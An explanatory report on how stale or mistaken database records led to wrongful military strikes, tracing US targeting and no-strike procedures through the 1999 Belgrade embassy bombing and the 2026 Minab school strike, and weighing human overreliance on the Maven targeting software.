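# Data and information errors that led to mistaken military strikes

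## How a place or person becomes a military target

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, find out where it is, decide whether they may attack it, and assign a weapon. Much of this is desk work, in which analysts record what a place or person is and where, and other officials review those records. A commander then approves the attack, and an aircrew or missile unit sends a weapon to the coordinates it receives. If an early record is wrong, the weapon can work as designed and still hit the wrong place or person.

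Such errors led to some of the best-known accidental attacks of recent decades. In 1988 the crew of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air flight 655, a civilian airliner, for a hostile fighter and shot it down. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, believing that the building housed a Yugoslav supply agency. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported US military investigators' preliminary finding that officers had used outdated data to work out the coordinates.

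Target records and target folders matter in nearly every such case. A target record is the database entry that gives the identity and position of a place or person and the reason for attacking it. A target folder is the set of documents on one proposed target that reviewers and commanders approve.

### Wrong information and other causes of civilian harm

Civilians also die in strikes where all the information was right. John Hamre, then US deputy secretary of defense, distinguished the causes of unintended damage for a committee of the US House of Representatives in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999). That year's NATO air campaign over Kosovo had attacked more than 900 targets with over 24,000 bombs and missiles, and the Pentagon counted 30 incidents of unintended damage.

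| Cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Intended target hit, civilians killed as well | 10 |
| Human error that identified the wrong target | 3 |
| Mechanical error | 2 |
| Human or mechanical, not yet determined | 14 |
| Legitimate target placed in the wrong building (the Chinese embassy) | 1 |

In one of the ten incidents in the top row, a guided bomb was already homing in on a railway bridge when a passenger train reached the aim point. The crew had targeted the right bridge, and a better database would not have saved the passengers. In the two mechanical cases, the hardware failed. Only the three wrong identifications and the embassy strike are clearly errors of information. Both kinds are misidentification, which means treating a civilian person or object as a military target because of a mistaken belief about what it is.

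That makes 4 incidents in 30, but the count was interim, from a review that had begun only the month before. If every undetermined case had turned out to be a mistake about the target, the figure would have been 18. The share was therefore between 13 and 60 percent, too wide a range to support any general claim about how common misidentification is. The count is also of incidents rather than deaths.

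Hamre was more confident about the system's ability to locate targets, and put its success rate at 99.9 percent, or about one failure in 900. That rate may be too high, because a mistaken strike on an ordinary office building next to the intended one might never be recorded as an error, unlike the bombing of an embassy, which comes to light within hours.

### The four stages

Hamre divided targeting into guidance, development, approval and execution. This section illustrates each stage with an invented target, a communications centre that an enemy army runs from an ordinary office block in a provincial town.

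The president and senior advisers issue guidance on how long and how intensely to fight, what to avoid, and which attacks a field commander may order without asking higher headquarters. They might decide that army communications are fair targets and that embassies are off limits. They do not examine individual buildings themselves, so they rely on people at lower levels to tell a communications centre from a clinic.

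During target development, analysts build the target's folder. *Target Development Standards* (2016), a rulebook from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, requires them first to establish the target's name, location and function. They then add a physical description, an account of what the place does for the enemy, the expected effect of losing it, the parts it cannot work without, and the sources for all of this.

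The folder next goes to the intelligence agencies for vetting, in which they check the accuracy of the intelligence. The standard participants are the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles maps and satellite images. They normally have ten working days to vet a batch of about 20 targets, or 48 hours if the command asks for a faster answer. Each agency votes within its own field of expertise and can concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain.

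An agency with no reporting of its own on a target is supposed to abstain during vetting. This is a sensible guard against circular validation, or checking a claim against a source derived from that claim. But a target folder can complete vetting even if an agency abstains. In a sample folder from the Joint Chiefs, two agencies concur, the National Security Agency abstains, and the NGA asks for an area marked "Unidentified Area" to be relabeled "Recreation Area" and listed among the civilian concerns. Vetting works best when, as in this example, someone with a different source notices what the first analyst missed. Commanders may skip vetting, though the Joint Chiefs advise against it.

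In the approval step, which the military calls validation, a senior officer decides whether the target fits the guidance and the law, after a recommendation from a legal adviser. According to Hamre, officials in 1999 asked whether the target was legitimate, what role it played in the enemy's system, and whether a different hour or direction of attack would spare bystanders. They did not normally ask how anyone knew that the target was in that building. The folder for the Belgrade strike did not describe how the target had been located, and Hamre thought senior officers would have challenged the method if they had seen it. He suggested that future folders describe the method, with stricter standards for city offices than for oil refineries, which are easier to recognise from the air. By 2016 the Joint Chiefs required a code showing how analysts had derived the coordinates.

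In the execution stage, the crew flies the mission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) makes weapons operators, analysts and commanders responsible for locating and identifying targets correctly. But a crew attacking fixed coordinates has little to check them against. Hamre found that the bomber crew over Belgrade had done exactly what its orders required.

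### The target database and its coordinates

Under the 2016 standards of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, most of what goes into a target folder comes from the Modernized Integrated Database, the national store of finished intelligence, which the DIA manages. Designated offices, called responsible producers, control the authoritative records for their subjects. An analyst elsewhere who spots a mistake files a change request, and the producer decides whether to make the change.

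Each installation has a "basic encyclopedia" number, in effect its serial number. A five-character suffix distinguishes the facilities within it, and a five-digit category code gives each one's function, such as 43410 for a hospital, 49610 for a primary or secondary school, and 77810 for an embassy. A protected building inside a military base can share the base's encyclopedia number, in which case the two differ in the database only by suffix, category code and usually name. Sometimes one place has two numbers, and the producer has to merge the records.

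Human targets also need identifiers. Analysts record each person's description, habits and, if available, photograph. A DIA centre assigns terrorism-related targets a separate identification number, which it does not enter in the main database.

The software's default text can make missing information look like something an analyst entered. If an analyst does not choose a confidence level for a remark, the system fills in "Truth Cannot Be Judged." If no agency raises a concern about nearby civilians, the record carries a standard line saying that none was submitted, which a hurried reader could take to mean that somebody looked and found nothing.

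Records also go out of date, so the Joint Chiefs tell commands to monitor approved targets continually and to limit how old the supporting intelligence may be. Once the intelligence passes that limit, the target comes off the list until it has been vetted and validated again. While the intelligence is within the limit, the target goes back to the agencies only if someone has observed a significant change in what it does. Target images prepared for long-term plans need to be rechecked every five years or, in a crisis, as quickly as possible before operations begin.

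The position in the database marks the approximate centre of a facility, and analysts must label it "for reference only" in target folders. They have to replace it if it is more than one nautical mile (1.85 km) from the true centre or falls outside the facility. To aim a weapon, certified staff measure a point from imagery, a procedure called mensuration. They preferably use a library of overlapping satellite images, which gives depth as well as position. They record the result to a thousandth of a second of arc, about three centimetres on the ground, and state the margin within which the true point should lie with 90 percent assurance.

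The coordinates are written much more precisely than they are accurate, which is why the margin is there. The gap between the given coordinates and the target's true position is called the target location error. Mensuration keeps this error small for whatever point the analyst has picked, but it doesn't show that the communications centre is in that office block rather than the one across the street.

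### The no-strike list and the damage estimate

US commands keep a no-strike list, a database of protected places, alongside their list of targets. According to the 2015 rules of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each regional command is responsible for the list in its area, while DIA specialists maintain the underlying data on schools, embassies, religious sites and medical facilities. The most sensitive category also covers refugee camps, aid organisations and dams, while housing, markets and most public utilities are in a less sensitive one. Officers must check a target against the latest list before attacking it.

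A command can draft its no-strike list by searching the database for the relevant category codes. If a school's record carries the code for a barracks, the search will miss it, and checking the target against the list will show no conflict. Engineers call this a common-cause error, in which one mistake makes several apparently separate sources wrong at once. Commands can reduce the risk by taking in reports from diplomats, allies and aid groups, and they may add a place to the list before anyone has verified it. Hamre judged the no-strike system inadequate in 1999 because it depended on databases that nobody updated well enough.

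A place can lose its protected status if the enemy uses it for military purposes. Analysts then add a second record for it with a hostile code. If the place shows no sign of returning to civilian use after 12 months, the Joint Chiefs recommend removing the civilian record and leaving only the military one, subject to further review. If a hospital reopened after that, it would still have only a military record unless somebody noticed the change.

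The collateral damage estimate covers the area around the target. An analyst draws a circle around the target, with a radius that combines the weapon's likely error and the reach of its effects. If no protected object lies inside, the estimate is "low" and the work stops. If one does, the analyst moves through up to five levels, trying smaller weapons, delayed fuzes or other restrictions. In the first three levels, the analyst aims to keep the chance of serious wounds below 10 percent for an unprotected person standing outside the radius. In the fifth, the analyst estimates casualties from population tables, and under the 2015 rules that estimate determines whether the strike must go to a higher authority.

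A collateral damage estimate leaves out weapon malfunctions and people whose presence nobody can predict, such as drivers and pedestrians. It also assumes that the target is what the target folder describes, and identifying the target is not mainly the damage analyst's job. The estimate covers civilians near a military target, or inside one that is also known to have a civilian use, so it would not count the pupils in a school wrongly coded as a barracks. The imagery used should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver, but the Joint Chiefs note that this rule does not require anyone to update the target's database entry.

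### Planned and fleeting targets

The procedure described so far suits a target that will still be there in a month. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the main US doctrine on the subject, calls this deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period, such as a missile launcher leaving a tunnel, or a car that analysts think belongs to a wanted man. Staff still have to check these targets against the no-strike list, but the targets may never have had a full folder or a vote by the agencies. Troops may attack a protected building before anyone has changed the lists if they are under fire from it, or if intelligence confirms its military use and time is short.

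A planned strike can result from an error that has stayed in a record for years, through several reviews. In a strike on a fleeting target, the error is more likely to come from a live video feed, an intercepted phone or an informant, and anyone who might catch it has only minutes to do so.

War blurs the distinction, because even planned targets come up for attack all at once. NATO took its whole Kosovo campaign to get through about 900 targets. In the 2026 Iran war, US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours with help from Maven, a data and targeting platform that uses AI models, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. At the recommended 20 targets per session, vetting 1,000 targets would take 50 sessions, so most of the checking has to be done long before the first strike and repeated if the records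 have aged. The New York Times reported that Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, is responsible for checking what the DIA supplies, and that officers should use NGA imagery to update older data but sometimes don't in the opening days of a war.

### The legal duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military and not civilians or civilian objects. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it. However, the duty to verify is also part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross lists the duty as Rule 16 in its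 study of customary law.

Whether a mistaken strike is lawful depends largely on whether the attacker took "feasible" precautions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define these as precautions that are practically possible, given the information reasonably available at the time and all the circumstances, military and humanitarian. On this reading, the legal test is the attacker's effort rather than the outcome. An officer who attacks a school after every practicable check has indicated that it is a barracks has made a terrible mistake but has not necessarily broken the law.

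Cases are harder to judge when someone outside the planning team had the correct information. A few US officials knew where the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was, Hamre testified, but nobody consulted them while developing the target. Whether their knowledge was "reasonably available" to the planners depends on how widely a government should be expected to search its own offices. The time available also matters, since a check that soldiers under fire could not have made may have been feasible for a building that had been on a target list for years.

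## Finding a building from its address: the Belgrade embassy bombing

Around midnight on 7 May 1999, a B-2 bomber that had flown from Missouri dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in New Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 embassy staff. The crew had orders to destroy the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the Yugoslav war effort. That June Thomas Pickering (1999), a US under secretary of state, explained to the Chinese government how the mistake had happened, in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*. The CIA had proposed the target, and in July its director, George Tenet (1999), gave much the same account in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* to the House committee that also heard Hamre.

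The CIA was new to preparing complete target nominations. It usually advised on which types of target mattered most and left the coordinates to the military. But commanders wanted more targets as the air campaign ran longer than NATO had hoped, and this time CIA officers prepared the whole nomination, including the coordinates. It was the only target the agency nominated in the war.

A New York Times investigation by Steven Lee Myers in April 2000 traced the nomination to the Counter-Proliferation Division, a small CIA office that tracked the spread of missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to a summary of Myers's findings by the media-watch group FAIR, *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*, the office had no experience of targeting or of the Balkans, although the CIA had a targeting unit elsewhere. One of the office's analysts downloaded a targeting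 form from a secure Pentagon computer, filled it in and sent it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The form made the proposal look further advanced than it was.

### From a street address to coordinates

The CIA had the directorate's correct address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates. In mid-April, an officer tried to find the address on two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None showed the directorate. The 1989 map was older than the Chinese embassy's move to New Belgrade in 1996, and the 1996 map left the embassy out. The 1997 map had no street numbers and still showed the embassy in the old city, with an unidentified building at its real site.

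Tenet testified that the officer then used "intersection" and "resection", two techniques that the US military teaches for finding distant or inaccessible points. In intersection, a soldier who wants to mark a distant radio mast on a map takes a compass bearing to it from a crossroads shown on the map, and draws a line in that direction from the crossroads. The soldier then does the same from a bridge further along the road, and the mast stands where the two lines cross. In resection, a lost soldier takes bearings to a mast and a church that are already on the map, draws lines back from them, and finds his own position where the lines meet.

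An officer in Washington could not take bearings in Belgrade and used house numbers instead. According to Pickering, the officer marked three buildings with known addresses on the 1997 map: the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer then drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that the house numbers there would match those at the other end of each line.

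An invented street plan shows how this method can fail. Two avenues run north to south, and a hotel stands at number 2 on the eastern one, at its southern end. A line due west from the hotel meets the other avenue at number 2 only if that avenue's numbering also starts in the south, level with the first. If it starts in the north, number 2 is at the far end of the street, and a map without house numbers would not show this. The method also assumes that odd and even numbers fall on the same sides of both streets, and that the numbering continues where a street changes its name. Several of these assumptions were false in New Belgrade. Using three reference buildings gave little protection, because all three lines depended on the same assumptions about numbering and could agree with one another even if they were all wrong.

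The building the officer chose was the embassy, which actually stood on a small side street. The target location error was the distance from there to the directorate, about 300 metres.

Tenet and Pickering understated the problem when they said the method was too approximate for aiming bombs. If a soldier locates a mast using compass bearings that are slightly off, the mast is still near where the lines cross, and the soldier can estimate how near. A wrong guess about house numbers can put the estimated location any distance from the real one.

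### Why the checks passed

The CIA reviewed the nomination at three meetings, but nobody at them explained or questioned how the officer had found the building. The agency had no written procedure for such work. According to the CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999), the agency's Balkan specialists followed the discussion on the office software but took no direct part because they had no special knowledge that would have corrected the mistake. Tenet admitted that he would have approved the package himself, because he would have assumed that someone at the working level had already asked the obvious questions.

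The target folder therefore reached the military with coordinates but without their provenance, the record of where they came from and how and when someone obtained them. It also carried no warning that the location was uncertain. Hamre's complaint about the missing method makes sense, because a reviewer could not tell a surveyed position from a guess based on hotel addresses.

Each group also relied on the others to catch errors. At the U.S. Defense Department's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999), three days after the strike, a senior intelligence official conceded that working out a location from nearby addresses was imprecise, and said that this was why the system had multiple checks. But the people running those checks treated the location as already confirmed, and Tenet said in July that "everybody assumed someone else would validate it".

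Analysts studied satellite images of the site and saw a building of five or six storeys, a lower one that could have been a warehouse, and a fence, but no flags or seals. Officials at the May briefing thought this fitted the headquarters of a procurement agency, and added that the building's outline matched the map. But a matching outline proves only that a building of that shape stood there. Another senior intelligence official later told Myers that any imagery expert should have seen that the building looked nothing like a warehouse or a Serbian government building.

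That may be hindsight, because reviewers were mainly using the images to look for vulnerable sites nearby, and they did this with some care. Hamre told the committee that they noticed an athletic facility near the target, and that the attack took place at midnight partly because the facility would be empty then.

The no-strike check failed because every database that listed the Chinese embassy still had it at its old site, about four miles away. A CIA message to staff a week after the bombing (CIA, 1999) named the databases of the DIA, the European Command (the US headquarters for the region) and the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA, the forerunner of the NGA). Pickering told the Chinese that the databases of targets and of protected places had not been built independently, and that the outdated location had been duplicated among them. This was a common-cause error, so the agreement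 between the databases did not confirm the location.

The European Command's review included one check of the coordinates themselves. Reviewers compared the figures on the target data sheet with those a NIMA analyst had entered in the database, and the two agreed. This validation was circular because the database entry came from the same nomination, so the figures were almost bound to match. Such a comparison can catch a copying error, such as two swapped digits, but not a mistake in the original. The agreement also gives later readers the false impression that two sources support the location.

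Properly testing the location would have required starting again from the street address and finding the building another way, perhaps by asking someone who had lived in Belgrade. At the May briefing, a reporter asked whether anyone had worked out the coordinates from the address a second time. An official replied that, in retrospect, there should have been a process for that.

Other agencies in Washington should also have examined the target but did not. The CIA had sent its nomination to the Pentagon and, for information, to its own representative at the European Command. The command adopted the nomination and forwarded it for approval in what looked like a finished package. Hamre testified that officials accepted it at face value, and he thought they should have second-guessed it.

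### The officer who doubted the location

One CIA officer thought the building was the wrong one. He did not work on targeting and had heard of the nomination by chance, but he remembered seeing information a few years earlier that put the directorate a block away. In Myers's account, the officer raised this eight days before the strike with a NIMA official, who tried and failed to arrange a meeting between him and the officer who had chosen the building. NIMA later sent him six more images, which strengthened his doubts.

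On Tuesday 4 May he phoned an officer responsible for the target at the campaign's headquarters in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. He did not know the building was already on the strike list. That evening he found more support for his view, but he left for two days of training without passing it on. When he returned on the afternoon of Friday 7 May, he learned the attack was due that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to on Tuesday, and another officer in Naples told him the bomber was already on its way.

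The participants in that last call remember it differently. Tenet said that the CIA officer tried to say the building might not be the directorate's headquarters. The officers in Europe understood the CIA officer to mean that it still belonged to the directorate and was a legitimate target. *Two Victims in U.S. Raid Reportedly Were Spies* (Schmitt, 1999) gives a starker account from the Pentagon, in which the officer in Naples asked whether there was any reason to cancel the strike and was told there was none.

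Officers at the headquarters had the authority to stop a strike, and Hamre said they had used it several times during the campaign. But nobody in Naples took what they heard as a reason to use it. If the directorate was in another building, nobody knew who occupied this one, which was a much more serious doubt than whether the planners had picked the best of the directorate's offices. The news did not reach senior managers at the CIA either. In October 1999 the agency's accountability board was still asking why an officer, whose name is blacked out in the CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), had not told a supervisor about a conversation on the day of the strike.

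The Independent reported that in April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, and that Tenet commended the officer who had tried to present his doubts. Julian Dixon, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said that even if this officer had succeeded, it would not have shown that the system worked, because he became involved almost by chance. Still, unlike the formal reviewers, the officer had evidence about the directorate's location that did not come from the hotel addresses.

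### Why the databases still had the old embassy

The embassy's entry was a stale record, which had been correct until the embassy moved. Investigators suspect that outdated data also contributed to the Minab strike. Pickering acknowledged that the embassy's new address was in the phone book and on the diplomatic list, and that US officials had visited the building. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reported that the CIA later found in its own files an accurate map that a Belgrade bank had given out as promotional material.

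At first, officials searching old messages found no report of the embassy's move. They later found one from 1997 with the correct address. The report was mainly about something else, and nobody entered the address in the database. To correct the database, someone would have had to notice that this detail contradicted the existing record, and then change the record.

Tenet explained that the databases "are constructed to catalogue targets, not non-targets". Intelligence agencies gave priority to military sites because those could endanger American forces. They paid little attention to diplomatic buildings, except for US embassies, which might need to be evacuated. Managers cut database work first when money was tight, and staff saw it as unrewarding. Tenet blamed the overall budget less than the habit of moving people from this work to support current operations.

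Committee members were not fully satisfied. Nancy Pelosi said one agency had told the committee's investigators that Yugoslavia had the lowest intelligence priority. Tenet vehemently disagreed and said the Balkans had been in the top tier for years. He later acknowledged that producing databases might not have had the same priority as political and military reporting. That distinction is probably the most useful part of the exchange, because a government can watch a country closely and still neglect its records of addresses in the capital.

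Tenet also argued that the mistake would not have happened if the databases had contained the embassy's correct location. That is true of this strike, but only because the wrong building was an embassy. If the house numbers had led to an insurance office, even a perfect list of embassies would not have revealed the error.

### The dispute over intent

Beijing did not believe the American explanation. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000), Chinese officials told Pickering that the United States must have known where the embassy was, since it knew the layout of foreign missions in Belgrade. They found it illogical to locate an air target by an army field method. They also said that the United States updated its databases often and clearly separated targets from protected places, and that a failure at every level of review was inconceivable.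 The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured and $28 million for the property, but China continued to demand a full investigation and punishment of those responsible.

After the CIA disciplined staff in 2000, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) added that US maps clearly marked the embassy, and that the embassy and the intended target were half a kilometre apart and looked totally different. The ministry did not say which maps. It mainly argued that a country able to hit hundreds of targets accurately must have known where an embassy was. The US government admitted that some Americans did know, so the argument depends on whether the people who chose the target also knew.

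In October 1999 the Observer, a British newspaper, reported after an investigation with the Danish paper Politiken that NATO had bombed the embassy deliberately. According to the Irish Times' *Britain denies Chinese embassy bombed deliberately by NATO*, an unnamed NATO intelligence officer who had monitored Yugoslav broadcasts from Macedonia said that military radio signals stopped for 24 hours after NATO bombed President Milošević's residence on 23 April, then resumed from the embassy compound. A NATO flight controller in Naples said that a map of "non-targets" had shown the embassy in the right place, and that NATO took it off the list of non-targets after detecting the transmissions. Robin Cook, the British foreign secretary, said he knew of no evidence for the story, and NATO denied it.

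Both the Observer's account and what American officials told Schmitt supply a motive for a deliberate strike. The officials said that the bombs had destroyed the embassy's intelligence centre and that two of the three dead were intelligence officers rather than journalists. They insisted that they had learned where the centre was only after the attack. Its destruction is consistent with a deliberate strike, but five large bombs on one compound could also have hit it by accident.

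Pickering argued that a deliberate attack would have been senseless, because Washington needed China's support in the UN Security Council to settle the Kosovo conflict. He also pointed out that some of the database errors dated from 1997, when nobody could have foreseen the war. This makes it unlikely that plotters planted those errors, though someone who knew of an old error could have exploited it.

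Salon's *A "boneheaded" bombing* (2000) reported that William Arkin, a military analyst and critic of the air campaign, had concluded that the bombing was a blunder. FAIR objected that Arkin had interviewed only American personnel about a story whose sources were mostly European. Myers then spoke to more than 30 officials in Washington and Europe and found no evidence of a deliberate act, although none of his unnamed sources was identifiably European. He did quote General Jean-Pierre Kelche, France's chief of defence staff, who said he had not objected to the target because he understood it to be an arms storage facility. Andrew Rosenthal, the newspaper's foreign editor, called the CIA's explanation "bizarre" in an interview with FAIR, and In These Times quoted his view that the Observer's article was "not terribly well-sourced".

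The evidence for an accident is stronger. Named officials gave a detailed account that embarrassed their own agencies. The internal CIA memo on the Balkan specialists, written within two weeks of the bombing, also describes the strike as a misidentification. A small group acting in secret could have deceived the memo's writers too, but the only evidence offered for such a group is anonymous testimony. The two accounts conflict most directly over whether the planners' list of protected places showed the embassy at its new address before the attack. A dated copy of that list from April 1999 would be better evidence than either side has offered.

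## Records that go out of date: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader, and US databases still listed it as military. That description was once accurate but went out of date when the building's use changed, whereas the Chinese embassy's record was wrong in 1999 because the embassy had moved.

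The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the public knows about the database mainly through unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. The evidence about the building is stronger because reporters and human rights researchers could trace its history in dated satellite images.

### From naval building to school

The New York Times found that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Reuters narrowed this range with an image from mid-2015 that already shows the wall (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*). Bloomberg judged that the walls and separate entrances were finished by 2017, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September. The three dates are compatible if the wall came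 first and the entrances later.

Other changes made the new use easier to recognise. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, and three entrances opened to the public. By 2018 the site had a football pitch, playground markings, rows marked out for assembly and murals on the outer walls. Nobody has established exactly when the school opened, but Reuters concluded that it had been operating since at least 2018.

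The school belonged to a network of 59 schools affiliated with the IRGC, and its website gave its address as "behind Asef Brigade", a missile unit under the IRGC navy. The affiliation helps explain why the school stood next to a base, but it does not make a primary school a military target. The website also had dozens of photographs of pupils, a local business listing showed a sign reading "Girls School", and the school appeared on Google Maps.

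In *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, Amnesty International (2026) describes an image from 1 December 2025 that shows people in front of the school and paintwork that looked newer than in September 2024. The base next door had new gates and probably two new guard positions. An analyst comparing that image with one from 2013 would have had good reason to give the two sites separate records.

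### A correction in the wrong system

In 2019 one analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, Bloomberg reported in June 2026. The tool was not linked to the Modernized Integrated Database, the official store of target records, and the note never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the June findings, adds that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

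A remark like this does not correct the target record unless someone also files a change request. If the systems had been linked, the remark could have appeared beside the record whenever anyone opened it. Without a link, the correction depended on the analyst filing that request, or on a later reviewer searching another system with no hint that it held anything relevant. The 1997 message with the Belgrade embassy's new address went astray in much the same way.

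It is not public whether the Minab analyst filed a change request, or whether the remark called the building a school or mentioned only new walls. These details matter for assigning blame, because an office that ignored a request made a different mistake from an analyst who assumed that a note in one system would be visible in the others.

The official database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. When Bloomberg asked about the delay, a spokesperson for the DIA, which runs both systems, spoke in general terms about how thoroughly its analysts work.

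The Decoder reported that officials reviewed the building several times after it had changed, but nobody updated the database. One explanation is that reviewers used old pictures. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. If that figure is right, even the old imagery should have raised doubts, because the murals and the pitch had been there for at least a year by then, and an analyst had noticed in 2019 that something was different.

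The label on the record may explain why the error wasn't corrected. A reviewer told that a building belongs to a naval base could take painted asphalt for a parade ground. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, an essay comparing Minab with Belgrade, suggests that the whole compound received a single basic encyclopedia number before 2013, when all of it was military. If so, a reviewer could have confirmed that the base was still active and renewed the school's record with it. The essay presents this as plausible, and no official has confirmed it.

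Iran's navy was also not a high priority. The New York Times reported that the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. He still said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

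### The approval and the strike

According to CNN, the databases did contain a warning. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, July 2026) reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

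If that account is accurate, the commanders set aside one of the few safeguards that work even when nobody suspects a target has changed. Under the Joint Chiefs' rules, old intelligence is reason enough to vet a target again.

It is unclear whether Central Command asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target before the war, although a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a further review that normally takes place 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If the reviewers notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. The weakness of this process is that the software looks for changes only after a person suspects one.

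Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours left less time for extra confirmation, and nobody from the Pentagon's much-reduced civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. But the compound had probably been on a target list for years and, unlike a mobile missile launcher, could not move while someone checked a new photograph. The time pressure therefore came from the decision to attack so many places at once.

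The missiles hit the building they were aimed at. According to sources cited in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), the school building itself was on a US target list. The New York Times reported that the DIA had sent the target to Central Command with a code marking it as military. Reuters found that the school and at least six buildings in the compound were the only places hit within five kilometres between 28 February and 2 March, which also suggests that each building was deliberately targeted.

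President Trump at first blamed inaccurate Iranian munitions. But four of five experts who watched a video of a missile hitting the compound told Reuters it was probably a Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to use in the war. The fifth thought it was a glide bomb. The video shows a strike on the base rather than the school, so it is evidence, but not proof, that the United States hit the school. The preliminary finding of the military's investigators is stronger evidence.

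Sources differ on how many missiles hit the school. The Associated Press reported at least one. A teacher who was in the yard described two, less than a minute apart, and Iranian officials in Geneva also counted two. A spokesman for Iran's education ministry said three. Some of the disagreement may come from counting different areas. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles hit the whole compound, and Reuters saw signs of at least seven explosions across the school and base.

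The school was already closing because the war had begun, and many parents had half an hour or less to fetch their children. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion the principal and a teacher moved pupils into the prayer room, which the second missile hit.

Iran's state broadcaster reported 40 dead within hours of the strike, and the education ministry counted 149 dead pupils the next day. Later totals from Iranian officials and state media ranged from 168 to 182. In April the local prosecutor lowered the official figure from 168 to 156 after forensic work that included DNA tests. That count consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month foetus. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The prosecutor's and Airwars' figures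 are more reliable than the earlier ones because about 40 percent of the bodies could not at first be identified. The downward revision also adds to the prosecutor's credibility.

### Whether AI was to blame

Officials told The New York Times in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were responsible, and that human error was the more likely cause. A week later, Albergotti argued that AI would probably have avoided the mistake. He wrote that people had compiled the target list over decades and had missed both the changes in the imagery and public information that a simple internet search would have found.

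That argument is persuasive about how the record became wrong, but less persuasive about why nobody corrected it before the strike. Albergotti's sources included former officials describing how targeting normally works, and he could not say whether anyone had asked for software to check the site. He also called the changes in the imagery subtle, which is hard to reconcile with bright murals and a football pitch.

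Bloomberg's September investigation focused on the failure to catch the error. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the AI in the Maven Smart System. The Minab site went into Maven with other candidates, labelled as an IRGC facility, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected the system to flag outdated records or contradictory intelligence, though it is not clear why.

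Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-check the intelligence behind a target.

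The two explanations are compatible. People let the record go out of date, and Maven processed the outdated record. But someone who believes that a program catches old records has less reason to look for them, so the program can contribute to an accident without malfunctioning. Palantir's defence addresses the data and the software, but not why users wrongly believed that Maven would catch old records. If the company's training or sales material encouraged that belief, Palantir deserves some of the blame. If officers simply assumed that a system with "AI" in its description would catch them, the fault lies mostly with the command that let them use it without proper instruction.

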